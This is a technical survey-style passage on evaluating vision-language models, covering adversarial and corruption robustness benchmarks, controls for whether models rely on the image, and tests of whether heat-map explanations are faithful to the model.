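Vatsa and colleagues recount a dispute over whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks, which shows how unequal test settings can affect such comparisons. Even the two studies that favoured transformers ran different tests. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tried natural corruptions, unfamiliar kinds of image and adversarial attacks, while Shao and colleagues used attacks with full access to the model and attacks transferred from other models.

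In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021), Bai and colleagues argued that comparisons between transformers and convolutional networks had been unfair because the networks differed in size, training data and training methods. They compared a small transformer, DeiT-S, with a convolutional network of similar capacity, ResNet-50, and gave both the same optimiser, settings and schedule of altered training images, according to *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025). With the transformer's training recipe, the convolutional network withstood attacks about as well as the transformer did. The transformer still did better on images unlike the training data, which Bai and colleagues attribute to its attention-based architecture.

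On this evidence, transformers are more robust than convolutional networks to natural change but not to attacks. Even the corrected comparison doesn't resolve the complaint by Vatsa and colleagues about attacks designed for convolutional networks, which is a case of the upper-bound problem. An attack poorly suited to transformers will overstate their robustness, so running the same attack on both networks doesn't guarantee a fair test.

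### How image classification standardised its attacks

Croce and Hein's *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) addresses much of the problem of attack strength. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if the model withstands all of them. Three of the attacks use the model's gradients, which show how its scores respond to small changes in each pixel, and the fourth needs only the model's outputs. In their tests, some of the attacks failed badly on certain classifiers, but at least one always worked well. They also fixed the settings for all datasets and models, so testers can't weaken an attack by tuning it poorly.

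*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) explains that AutoAttack became popular partly because it addressed a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues. Under the checklist, testers should use diverse attacks, confirm that each search has run to completion, and design adaptive attacks, which are made for the particular defence. AutoAttack covers the first two points, but its set of attacks is fixed, so it can't be tailored to every new defence.

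RobustBench, a public leaderboard, partly makes up for this. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it covered more than 120 defended models by 2022 and listed each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the lowest accuracy known under any attack. When another attack does more damage than AutoAttack, the second figure is lower, and readers can see that the standard test was too lenient.

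*VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness, but criticises it for listing no ordinary, undefended models. Without these reference results, which RobustBench has lacked for years, readers can't see how much everyday accuracy a model loses when a defence is added. *VanillaBench* adds them and finds that recent defended models come closer to the accuracy of undefended models than early ones did, though the gap is still substantial, especially on harder datasets.

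AutoAttack doesn't transfer neatly to VLMs because it was built for classifiers, which score each class on a fixed list. A VLM that writes free text has no such list, so the tester must decide when an answer has changed enough to be wrong. An adversary can also alter the question, not just the image. Researchers have attacked VLMs in many ways, and broad benchmarks such as MultiTrust-X include robustness tasks, but none of these is a shared set of attacks with a leaderboard that records when someone has beaten it.

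### Natural corruptions and VLMs

Work on natural changes to images is closer to a standard. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) applied 49 kinds of alteration to the images in two question sets, MMBench and MMMU-Pro. They used 42 of these at three strengths and the other seven, such as turning the image upside down, at one, for 133 settings in all. They kept the questions fixed and deliberately excluded attacks. The main comparison covers nine open models.

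The gap between average and worst performance is large even without an adversary. On MMBench, Qwen3-VL-4B lost about 2 percentage points on average over the 133 settings (calculated from the published ratios), but 26.3 points in the worst one. That setting applies the same alteration to every image. Robust accuracy would use the worst alteration for each image separately, so over the same 133 settings it could only be equal to or lower than the accuracy in the worst setting.

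How bad an image looked to a person did not reliably predict how hard it was for the models. Strong darkening lowered the nine models' MMBench scores by 1.6 points, while a mild distortion called glass blur lowered them by 8.1. The largest losses, of up to 34 points, came from resampling the image or warping its geometry.

Some of the alterations can change the right answer. Inverting the colours lowered the MMBench score by 10.1 points and mirroring the image left to right lowered it by 6.9, but the scoring always used the original answer. A model that correctly reported the changed colour of a bus, or the side of the road it now appeared on, would get no credit. Part of these drops may therefore come from correct answers about the altered image.

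### Insensitivity can pass for robustness

A model that ignores the image gives the same answer however the image is changed, so its robust accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy at every $\varepsilon$. A robustness score therefore needs to be reported with a measure of how much the model relies on the image. Saxena and colleagues test each model with and without the image and call the difference in accuracy "visual gain". It averaged 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, whose questions rely more on reasoning and general knowledge.

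The table shows MMMU-Pro results for four of the nine models. The last column, calculated from the other figures, is the worst drop divided by the gain from the image.

| Model | Accuracy | Gain from the image | Worst drop | Worst drop as a share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B | 31.2% | 7.4 points | 5.6 points | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 31.5% | 7.1 points | 7.4 points | 104% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 41.0% | 14.2 points | 12.3 points | 87% |
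| Qwen3-VL-30B | 40.7% | 17.0 points | 14.5 points | 85% |

A model can have a small worst drop because it gained little from the image. Qwen3-VL-4B's worst drop is about half that of Qwen3-VL-30B, but it erased the small accuracy gain the 4B model had got from the image. Across all nine models, those that gained more from the image tended to have larger worst drops (a rank correlation of about 0.7, calculated from the published results). Dividing the worst drop by the gain corrects for this, but the ratio is unstable when the gain is small. Each MMMU-Pro accuracy figure here is based on 532 questions, so it is uncertain by about four points either way.

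*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gives an exact definition of an image-blind model: the probabilities that it assigns to the possible answers don't change with the image. The paper also shows when training will tolerate one. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the training loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{best blind}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} = \beta, \qquad \beta = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V)$$

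where $H(A \mid Q)$ is the uncertainty about the answer for someone who knows the question, and $H(A \mid Q, V)$ the uncertainty once they also see the image. So $\beta$ is the information that the image adds.

Suppose a dataset asks only whether the toilet in a photograph is white, the photograph always shows the answer, and the answer is yes 95% of the time. Then $\beta$ is 0.29 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if the answers were evenly split. A model that always gives "yes" a probability of 95% is already close to the lowest possible loss. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* adds that the language part of a VLM has usually been heavily trained beforehand, so it can give such answers from the start, which leaves the vision part little error to learn from.

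### Controls for image reliance

Testers commonly check whether an answer depends on the image by removing the image, replacing it with a blank one, or swapping it for the image from another question.

Removing the image is the simplest way to test whether a model uses it, but this also changes the form of the input, so the result depends on how the prompt deals with the missing image. *MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks without their images. The model did worse on all three when it was told that the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when it was simply asked the question. A tester who used only the guessing prompt would have underestimated how much the model could answer from text.

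Asadi and colleagues tested models on 200 questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models described the missing image without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time.

A blank image keeps the usual input format, but a plain grey rectangle is an odd input, and the model may report that it shows nothing. Swapping in a different image avoids both problems because the input is still an ordinary picture with an ordinary question. *LookBack* (2026) uses random swaps for this reason. But the replacement may support the same answer. If most chest scans in a test are healthy, a model that reads scans perfectly will often give the same answer after a swap.

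Swapping an image can make some answers wrong and others right, so the net change in accuracy can understate the swap's effect. *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility* (2026), an audit of medical VLMs, therefore reports two rates. The visual-benefit rate is the share of questions that the model gets right with the original image and wrong with the replacement, and the visual-harm rate is the reverse. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, with 30 of the first kind and 20 of the second, accuracy differs by only 10 points, although the swap changes whether 50 answers are correct. The audit also records how often the model's chosen option changes, including changes from one wrong answer to another.

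The result of a swap also depends on the replacement. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) replaced the model's internal record of one image with its record of another. Unrelated replacements changed accuracy by about one point, while replacements chosen to imply a different answer could shift the model's answer towards the implied one. The paper interprets these results only as measures of sensitivity to the specified replacement, and makes no claim about how much the model uses the image in normal operation.

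*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) swaps the image partway through an answer, just as the model writes that it is taking a second look. The model noticed the change less often when it retained more of its earlier reasoning.

Researchers have not settled on a name or a formula for the result. The "visual gain" of Saxena and colleagues is the same subtraction as the "Image Reliance Score" in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), which applies it to VLMs that grade other models' answers. Asadi and colleagues instead divide accuracy without images by accuracy with them, but this ratio doesn't correct for guessing. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scores 80% with images and guesses at random without them gets a ratio of 62.5%, as if it retained most of its ability.

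### How many questions need the image

Asadi and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three general and three medical or biological. Without images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. Asadi and colleagues write that accuracy without images was always greater than the gain from adding them, but counts elsewhere in their paper don't fully agree. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of the 1,042 questions (32%) without images and scored 68.8% with them, a gain of 37 points. The two figures may come from different runs.

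They also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large benchmark of chest X-ray questions, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier VLM in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is strong evidence that the wording of ReXVQA reveals answers, but much weaker evidence about ordinary VLMs, which haven't been trained on half a million questions from the same source.

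Several teams have tried to count the questions that models can answer without seeing the image, using different counting rules. In *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* (2026), DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, gave 27 open models only the text of 33 datasets. "Faithful" in the title refers to questions that need the image and resemble real use, not to faithful explanations.

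| Source | Models | A question counts as answerable without the image if | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asadi and colleagues | 3 frontier models | any one of them gets it right | 74% to 77% on three benchmarks |
| *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* | 27 small open models | any one gets it right, or several where guessing is easy | 72% of general visual questions |
| *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* | 5 commercial models | any one of them gets it right | 46% over ten domains |

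Lucky guesses inflate these counts. If $M$ models guess independently among $N$ options, the chance that at least one is right is $1-(1-1/N)^M$, as the DatologyAI team points out. For the three models of Asadi and colleagues on a benchmark with five options, that is 49%, so guessing alone would have removed about half of MicroVQA, compared with the 77% they did remove. With 27 models and four options, guessing would remove nearly every question, so the DatologyAI team requires more than one model to answer correctly before it removes a multiple-choice question.

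Asadi and colleagues propose keeping only the questions that no candidate model can answer without the images. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing. The filtering probably keeps a disproportionate number of questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues say that scores on the remaining questions can be used to compare only the models used in the filtering.

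Benchmark designers can largely avoid questions that models can answer without the image. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, wrote four versions of each question for 540 images. Without the images, the open models scored between 1% and 9%. The share of such questions therefore varies widely between benchmarks, and no single figure describes the field. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, the accuracy gained from the image ranged from 1.2 points in one domain to 77.3 in another.

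A model that can answer a question without the image may still use the image when it has one, and reach the same answer. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that the output alone doesn't show whether the model used the image, and so compares responses with and without it as a proxy. A question can also come with visual evidence that models don't use. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the colour of a sidewalk, where "gray" is a safe guess whatever the photograph shows.

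To find out what each question requires without relying on a model's answers, they had people label 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks by whether the image alone, the text alone, either, or only the two together were enough to answer. Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*, use model behaviour instead. They gave 24 VLMs each question with both inputs, with only one, and with neither, then fitted a statistical model that splits ability into a base level, a part for each input, and a part that appears only when both are present. This method can detect questions that are answerable from the picture and the options without reading the question, which the no-image control misses.

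### Why one perturbation is not enough

The controls so far treat the image as one input, but an image holds many pieces of information, and a model may use some and ignore others. In *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026) prove how many changes a tester needs to tell which pieces the model uses. In their example, a VLM must report the speed of a droplet from a video of it falling past a ruler. The speed is the product of three inputs: the pixels the droplet moves per frame, the millimetres each pixel represents, and the frames per second.

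The tester can relabel the ruler so that every mark stands for twice the length. A model that measures properly must now report twice the speed. If the reported speed stays the same, the model isn't using the ruler, but it might be tracking the droplet or repeating a fixed number. Doubling the size of the whole frame, ruler included, shows which. The true speed is unchanged, but a model that tracks pixels and ignores the ruler will report double. The table gives the factor by which the reported speed should change under each doubling.

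| What the model does | Ruler relabelled | Frame enlarged | Stated frame rate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures properly | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Tracks the droplet, ignores the ruler | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Measures, but ignores the frame rate | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeats a fixed number | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No column by itself distinguishes all four. Khanbayov and colleagues prove the general rule for models whose output is a product of powers of the inputs, $\kappa\, v_1^{\theta_1} v_2^{\theta_2} \cdots v_n^{\theta_n}$, where $\theta_i = 0$ means that the model ignores input $i$. If a perturbation multiplies each input $v_i$ by $a_i$ and the output changes by a factor $r$, then

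$$\log r = \theta_1 \log a_1 + \theta_2 \log a_2 + \cdots + \theta_n \log a_n$$

Each perturbation thus gives one linear equation in $n$ unknowns, so finding all of them takes at least $n$ independent perturbations. Relabelling the ruler by a factor of 10 as well as 2 adds no independent equation. A single perturbation can still show whether the model uses the input it changes, but not what else, if anything, the model relies on.

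They also calculate the best score a model could get without using the video. In one part of the test, the model must read the ruler's scale, which comes in three versions in equal numbers. Any fixed answer can match at most one version, so the best such score is one in three. The three VLMs did far worse. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-30B were never right in 243 attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was right once in 240. They mostly gave round values such as 1 millimetre per mark, while the real marks were 1.5875 millimetres apart. When the researchers told the same models to ignore the video and always report the true original value, all three scored 33.3%.

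The experiment was small, with 27 clips from one physical setup, and only Qwen2.5-VL-7B was tested with all three perturbations. Its responses didn't fit the formula, because halving the ruler's scale implied one value of $\theta$ and doubling it implied another of opposite sign. The theorem therefore couldn't be used to identify what this model relied on, although its near-constant answers suggest that it hardly used the ruler. The model also misread the marks in a still frame as 1 millimetre apart, so part of the failure may come from difficulty reading the ruler. The logical point doesn't depend on these results and applies beyond droplets. Khanbayov and colleagues note that tests of explanations often change an input in the same way and report the effect without giving the score an insensitive model would get.

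Evidence from everyday photographs also suggests that image reliance has several parts. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) measured how much models depend on particular cues when asked whether an object is present. To test reliance on the surrounding scene, they erased the object but left the things that usually appear with it, then subtracted the model's error on an unrelated absent object in the same edited image. To test reliance on written words, they pasted in a sentence denying that the object was there, then subtracted the model's error with a sentence that agreed it was. The subtractions are meant to remove errors that any edit might cause.

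Across 18 models, reliance on text did not reliably predict reliance on the scene (rank correlation −0.34, 95% interval −0.76 to 0.20). However, reliance on a specific cue helped predict vulnerability to attacks that exploit it. Among nine models that Mohammad and Younis had not used to design their score, reliance on pasted words predicted which models would be fooled by a misleading sticker in a real photograph, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

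## Testing whether a heat map is faithful to the model

Mohammad and Younis edited photographs and counted errors over many questions to find out what models rely on. A heat map is meant to give similar information about a single answer, usually by showing scores as colours over the photograph. If a model answers that a dog is brown, a map that highlights the dog looks plausible, but it doesn't prove that those patches produced the answer. To test whether a map is faithful, researchers usually remove the highest-scoring parts of the input and see how the model's output changes.

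### How the methods make a map

Every method needs a number to explain, usually the model's probability or raw score for its answer. Call it $F$.

Attention methods reuse the weights that the model computes anyway. The simplest version takes the last layer's weights as the map. By then, however, each token holds information from many patches, so a weight on a token is not a weight on the patch it started as. Attention rollout follows the mixing through all the layers:

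$$R_L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(A_L + I)\,R_{L-1}, \qquad R_0 = I$$

Here $A_L$ holds the attention weights of layer $L$, averaged over its parallel attention units, and the identity matrix $I$ represents the part of each token that the layer passes on unchanged. The heat map is the row of the final $R$ for the token the model uses to produce its answer. The factor of ½ assumes that every layer keeps half of each token and takes the other half from attention, regardless of the actual proportions in the trained network.

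Gradient methods measure how $F$ responds to tiny changes in the input. Saliency uses the size of the gradient, and input-times-gradient multiplies the gradient by the input. Suppose $F = 3x_1 - 2x_2$, with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$. Saliency gives scores of 3 and 2, so $x_1$ ranks first. Input-times-gradient gives 3 and −4, so $x_2$ has the score with the larger magnitude, and the minus sign marks it as evidence against the answer. Both calculations are correct, but saliency describes a small change to the input, while input-times-gradient describes the difference from an input of zero.

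Gradients can also vanish. If $F$ equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and then stays flat, the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero although $x$ clearly matters. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a reference input $x'$ to the real one:

$$\text{score} = (x - x') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \gamma(x - x')\big)}{\partial x}\, d\gamma$$

With a reference of 0, the average gradient in this example is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the full rise in $F$. The tester has to choose the reference, and a different choice can give a different score.

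Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used methods, works on feature maps inside the network, which are grids that record where a learned pattern appears. It averages the gradient over the $Z$ locations of each feature map $A^k$ to get a weight, then adds up the weighted maps:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial F}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{map} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A^k\Big)$$

Negative totals become zero, so the map shows only what supports the answer. Another method multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of $F$ with respect to that weight, so each weight gets a positive or negative sign.

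Perturbation methods need only the model's outputs. Occlusion slides a grey patch over the image and records how far $F$ drops at each position. RISE hides random regions of the image with thousands of different masks, then averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left $F$ high. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered copies of the image. These methods can be slow. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) measured about 11 seconds per image for occlusion, compared with about 27 milliseconds for Grad-CAM.

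### Deletion and insertion

In a deletion test, the tester removes the image's patches in steps, from the highest heat map score to the lowest, and records the model's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly. The result is the area under the curve of confidence against the share of the image removed, so a smaller area is better. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the patches in the same order, so a larger area is better.

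Suppose an image has four equal regions. One heat map ranks them A, B, C, D, and another ranks them D, C, B, A. The table gives made-up values for the model's confidence as the tester removes regions in each order.

| Order of removal | 0% removed | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| D, C, B, A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.69 |

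The A-first map scores clearly better. Its insertion test goes through the images in the lower row from right to left, so its insertion score is 0.69. In general, a map's insertion score equals the deletion score of the same map with its patch order reversed, as long as both tests remove patches in the same way.

Deletion tests whether the top-ranked patches are necessary for the model's answer, while insertion tests whether they are sufficient. The two can disagree when an image contains more evidence than the answer requires. If a photograph shows two dogs and the question is whether there is a dog, removing either one may leave the model just as confident. A map that ranks one dog first would then do badly in the early steps of deletion but well on insertion, because that dog alone is enough for the model to answer yes.

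Occlusion maps have a built-in advantage in tests that evaluate patch scores by hiding patches, because occlusion produces its scores the same way.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness apply the same ideas at a few fixed cut-offs. DeYoung and colleagues introduced them in 2020 for text models. Let $f(x)$ be the model's confidence in its original answer, $x_{k\%}$ the input with only the top $k$% of features kept, and $x \setminus x_{k\%}$ the input with those features removed. With the cut-offs $B = \{5, 10, 20, 50\}$,

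$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{k \in B}\big[f(x) - f(x_{k\%})\big], \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{k \in B}\big[f(x) - f(x \setminus x_{k\%})\big]$$

Sufficiency measures how much the model's confidence drops when the model is given only the features the heat map ranks highest. A low value is good, which makes the name confusing. Comprehensiveness measures how much confidence drops when those features are removed, so a high value is good.

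For example, a model might have an original confidence of 0.80. If keeping only the top 5, 10, 20 and 50% of features gives confidences of 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, sufficiency is 0.15. If removing those features instead gives 0.70, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.25, comprehensiveness is about 0.33.

### The dispute over attention

In 2019, Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* and a study by Serrano and Smith found that features with large attention weights were not necessarily important to the prediction. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter disputed Jain and Wallace's experiments and argued that attention can be faithful in certain cases.

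Attention weights can mislead because they don't measure how each patch affects the answer. An attention layer outputs $\sum_j \alpha_j y_j$, where $\alpha_j$ is the weight given to patch $j$'s vector $y_j$. Suppose two patches have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and that at full weight the first would lower the answer's score by 1 and the second would raise it by 2. Their contributions are then −0.6 and +0.8, so the patch with more attention lowers the score.

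Attention weights also matter little when the vectors they combine are nearly the same, because any weighting gives nearly the same result. In 2020, Mohankumar and colleagues gave this as the reason attention fails to explain LSTMs, an older type of network for text.

Neither problem has to occur in a given model, so the formula can't show that attention is always unfaithful. Researchers have to test the particular model and method. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022; not the LLaVA team) argues that earlier tests checked whether large weights went with large effects, but not whether the effects went in the right direction.

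### The violation test

Liu and colleagues test the direction with a single removal. They take the feature $x^*$ with the largest weight $w$, ignoring signs, remove it, and calculate the fall in confidence in the original answer:

$$\Delta C = f(x) - f(x \setminus x^*), \qquad \text{violation} = 1 \ \text{ if } \ w(x^*)\cdot\Delta C < 0, \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

A positive weight implies that the feature supports the answer, so removing it should lower the model's confidence. Suppose a model is 70% confident that a photograph shows a donut, and the map gives its largest weight, +0.6, to one region. If removing that region raises confidence to 78%, then $\Delta C = 0.70 - 0.78 = -0.08$. The product of the weight and $\Delta C$ is −0.048, which is negative and so counts as a violation. The map would have passed if the weight had been −0.6, because the product would have been positive.

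The test's score is the share of cases with a violation. Liu and colleagues ran nine explanation methods on nine datasets, two of which, VQA 2.0 and GQA, consist of questions about images. They averaged the results over three ways of removing a feature: dropping its token, zeroing the attention to it, and replacing it with a blank token.

On VQA 2.0, raw attention had a violation ratio of 0.40, and attention times gradient had 0.06. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the gradient's sign, since raw attention weights are never negative and can't mark a region as evidence against the answer. Their results only partly support this, because multiplying attention by the gradient's sign alone gave 0.27, while multiplying it by the size alone, which leaves every weight positive, gave 0.25. The size must have helped by changing which region ranked highest.

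The figure of 0.06 also makes the method look better than it is. The next table shows averages over the two transformer VLMs in the study, VisualBERT and LXMERT. The third method uses only the last layer's attention, while the fourth combines attention and gradients from all layers.

| Method | Violation ratio (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
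|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.468 | 0.189 | 0.028 |
| Raw attention | 0.454 | 0.150 | 0.136 |
| Attention × gradient, last layer | 0.287 | 0.145 | 0.127 |
| Attention × gradient, all layers | 0.212 | 0.093 | 0.318 |

On these models, raw attention is hardly better than random scores at identifying the direction of the top feature's effect, and even the best method is wrong about one time in five. In separate experiments on text, violations became more common as the networks got deeper, which suggests the problem may be worse in today's much larger models.

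The older metrics did not detect the fault. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness give nearly equal scores to raw attention and to last-layer attention times gradient, though the two methods' violation ratios differ by 17 points. Liu and colleagues also compared groups of LXMERT's answers with different rates of violation. The older scores had nearly the same distribution when no map in a group had a violation as when every map did. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because the older metrics use many features at once. The second-ranked feature usually has the right sign, so it can hide an error in the first.

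The violation test has the opposite weakness, because a map can pass by getting its top feature right even if the rest is wrong. A rise in confidence of 0.001 also counts the same as a rise of 0.5. Defenders of attention can reply that an all-positive map was meant to show only importance, so the test judges it on something it was never meant to show. That is a fair reply for researchers who know how the map was made, but most people will take a highlighted region as the reason for the answer. Liu and colleagues don't conclude that attention maps are meaningless.

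### The choice of what replaces a patch

All these tests remove part of the input, but a network needs a value in every position, so the tester has to choose a replacement. A black square, like the blank images in tests of image reliance, is an unusual input, and the model may react to the square rather than to the missing evidence.

The choice of replacement can determine the test's result. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) trained a transformer to classify breast MRI scans as healthy, benign or malignant, then ran deletion tests on 116 scans with four replacements. The first two, a black patch and a white patch, had values outside the range of the test scans. The third used the darkest value in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, excludes the patch from the computation by stopping the model from attending to it. The table gives some of the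 deletion scores (lower is better).

| Method | Black patches | Darkest value | White patches | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

For the same model, scans and heat maps, the result depends on how patches are removed. With black patches, Grad-CAM is barely better than removing patches at random, and the 95% intervals overlap. With attention masking, it is better by 0.176 and the intervals are far apart. HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, is slightly worse than random with black patches but clearly better with attention masking.

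Poolpol and colleagues think that black patches are so unlike a scan that they disrupt the model wherever they appear. The random row fits this explanation, since confidence collapsed quickly even when the tester chose patches without a map. Poolpol and colleagues recommend attention masking as the most principled option and note that it separates the methods better. But a test can separate methods and still rank them wrongly. A scan with missing patches may also be unlike the complete scans a model was trained on. Convolutional networks have no attention to mask, so this test can't be used on them.

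In an earlier solution from 2019, Hooker and colleagues also removed the high-scoring pixels from the training images and retrained the model, so that the model would be used to seeing gaps. Several heat-map methods then did little better than choosing pixels at random. But retraining produces a different model from the one the map was supposed to explain.

The comparison also depends on whether a map is specific to one class. Grad-CAM explains one class, such as "malignant", whereas attention rollout gives the same map whichever class the user asks about. With attention masking, Grad-CAM scores 0.336 and attention rollout 0.413, where lower is better. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, so that the result no longer depended on the class chosen, its score rose to 0.475 and attention rollout came out ahead. They don't claim that averaging is the best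 way to make a map that doesn't depend on class, so the reversal may partly be due to the averaging method.

Two methods can also get the same score while producing different maps. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout had equal overall deletion scores, but their maps for healthy scans were visibly different. A radiologist would get a different explanation of the model depending on which map they saw, and the deletion test gives no reason to prefer either.

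The study is small, and the classifier was right only 57% of the time. Poolpol and colleagues point out that an explanation can be faithful even to a poor model, but they don't know whether their ranking of methods would hold for a stronger model.

### Thirteen methods on eight networks

Nishankar and colleagues studied the effect of the network itself by applying 13 methods to one convolutional network and seven transformers of different designs, using the same 1,000 photographs and processing for all.

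The methods attention rollout and AttnLRP couldn't run on six of the seven transformers. Rollout needs a special token that gathers information from the whole image to produce the answer, and only the oldest design, ViT-B/16, has one. AttnLRP passes the output score backwards through the layers using rules written for standard attention, and it has none for the newer forms. A standard that required either method would exclude most of the transformers in the study.

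The ranking of methods also changed from one network to another. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings for two networks are identical, averaged 0.35 over all pairs of networks and was 0.17 between the convolutional network and one of the newest designs. Grad-CAM's hottest point fell on the object in 98% of images for the convolutional network but in 55% for that newer design, below the 61% expected from a random point.

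These rankings measure localization, meaning whether the heat falls on the object in the photograph. If a model uses the background instead, a faithful map should miss the object. The localization test was also very easy, as the 61% shows, because it counted any point in a rectangle around the object, and the rectangles covered 59% of the image on average. No method placed more than 60% of its heat within the object's exact outline, not even those that had scored 100% on the easier test.

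The benchmark found no statistically significant difference in faithfulness between the methods on either of its two measures. The first, faithfulness correlation, hides random sets of pixels and checks whether hiding sets with higher heat-map scores changes the output more. All the averages were between −0.072 and 0.085, and the differences between methods were far from significant (p = 0.57). On the second measure, the differences fell just short of significance after a correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055).

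The settings may explain part of this. Each set contained 224 of the image's 50,176 pixel positions, less than half a percent, and hiding so few seldom changes a classifier's output much. Nishankar and colleagues also took the absolute value of every map before scoring it, so a region that counted strongly against the answer looked the same as one that supported it. The benchmark therefore can't detect the fault Liu and colleagues found, and it gives no credit to methods that get the sign right. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion about faithfulness correlation to the settings they used.

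The name of a heat map method doesn't fully specify it. Grad-CAM's average sensitivity to small changes in the image on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 in one test and 0.27 in a second test that used different software and a different layer.

### From classifiers to models that write

Both the MRI study and the 13-method benchmark tested image classifiers. A full VLM also reads text and may write a long answer, so the tester has to decide which number to use as the model's confidence and how to rank image patches against words.

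Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, ran deletion and insertion tests on Qwen3-VL-8B and other current VLMs. They keep the model's original response fixed and measure how probable it remains as parts of the input disappear. For a response of $n$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the score is

$$f(X) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t \mid X,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\Big)$$

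This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It avoids having to judge whether a new answer means the same as the old one, but it can hide a large change in a long response. If the probability of one token out of 100 falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and the others don't change, the score falls by only about 2%, even if that token is the final answer. Each token's probability also depends on the earlier words of the response, so once the text mentions a badge on a cap, the later words may stay probable without the image.

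This chain of written reasoning makes it hard to produce a faithful map. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the answer depends on an officer's cap. A method that follows only direct influence from the input to the answer ranks the cap 164th of 176 image patches. Following the single strongest path through the reasoning raises it to 51st, and adding up all the paths raises it to 2nd. Yuan and colleagues also found that existing methods tend to rank words and answer options above the relevant patches, so a reader can get the impression from the map that the model hardly used the image.

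Their own method, VTRACE, adds up all the paths and then rescales the image and text scores. On MMStar, a benchmark of visual questions, VTRACE had a deletion score of 0.352 when they removed only image patches, compared with 0.384 for AttnLRP. When they removed both patches and words, VTRACE scored 0.180 and AttnLRP 0.219. The design of the second comparison somewhat favours VTRACE, because the method's rescaling depends on how much the response's probability falls without the image or the text, and the test measures the same kind of fall.

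### Tasks with a known explanation

Removal tests have no correct answer to compare a heat map with, because nobody knows in advance which patches the model used. Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) try to provide one in *GridVQA-X*. Their images are grids of coloured shapes, with questions such as "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?" The answer depends on the targets (the red squares to the left) and the anchor (the blue circle), so a correct explanation should highlight only these.

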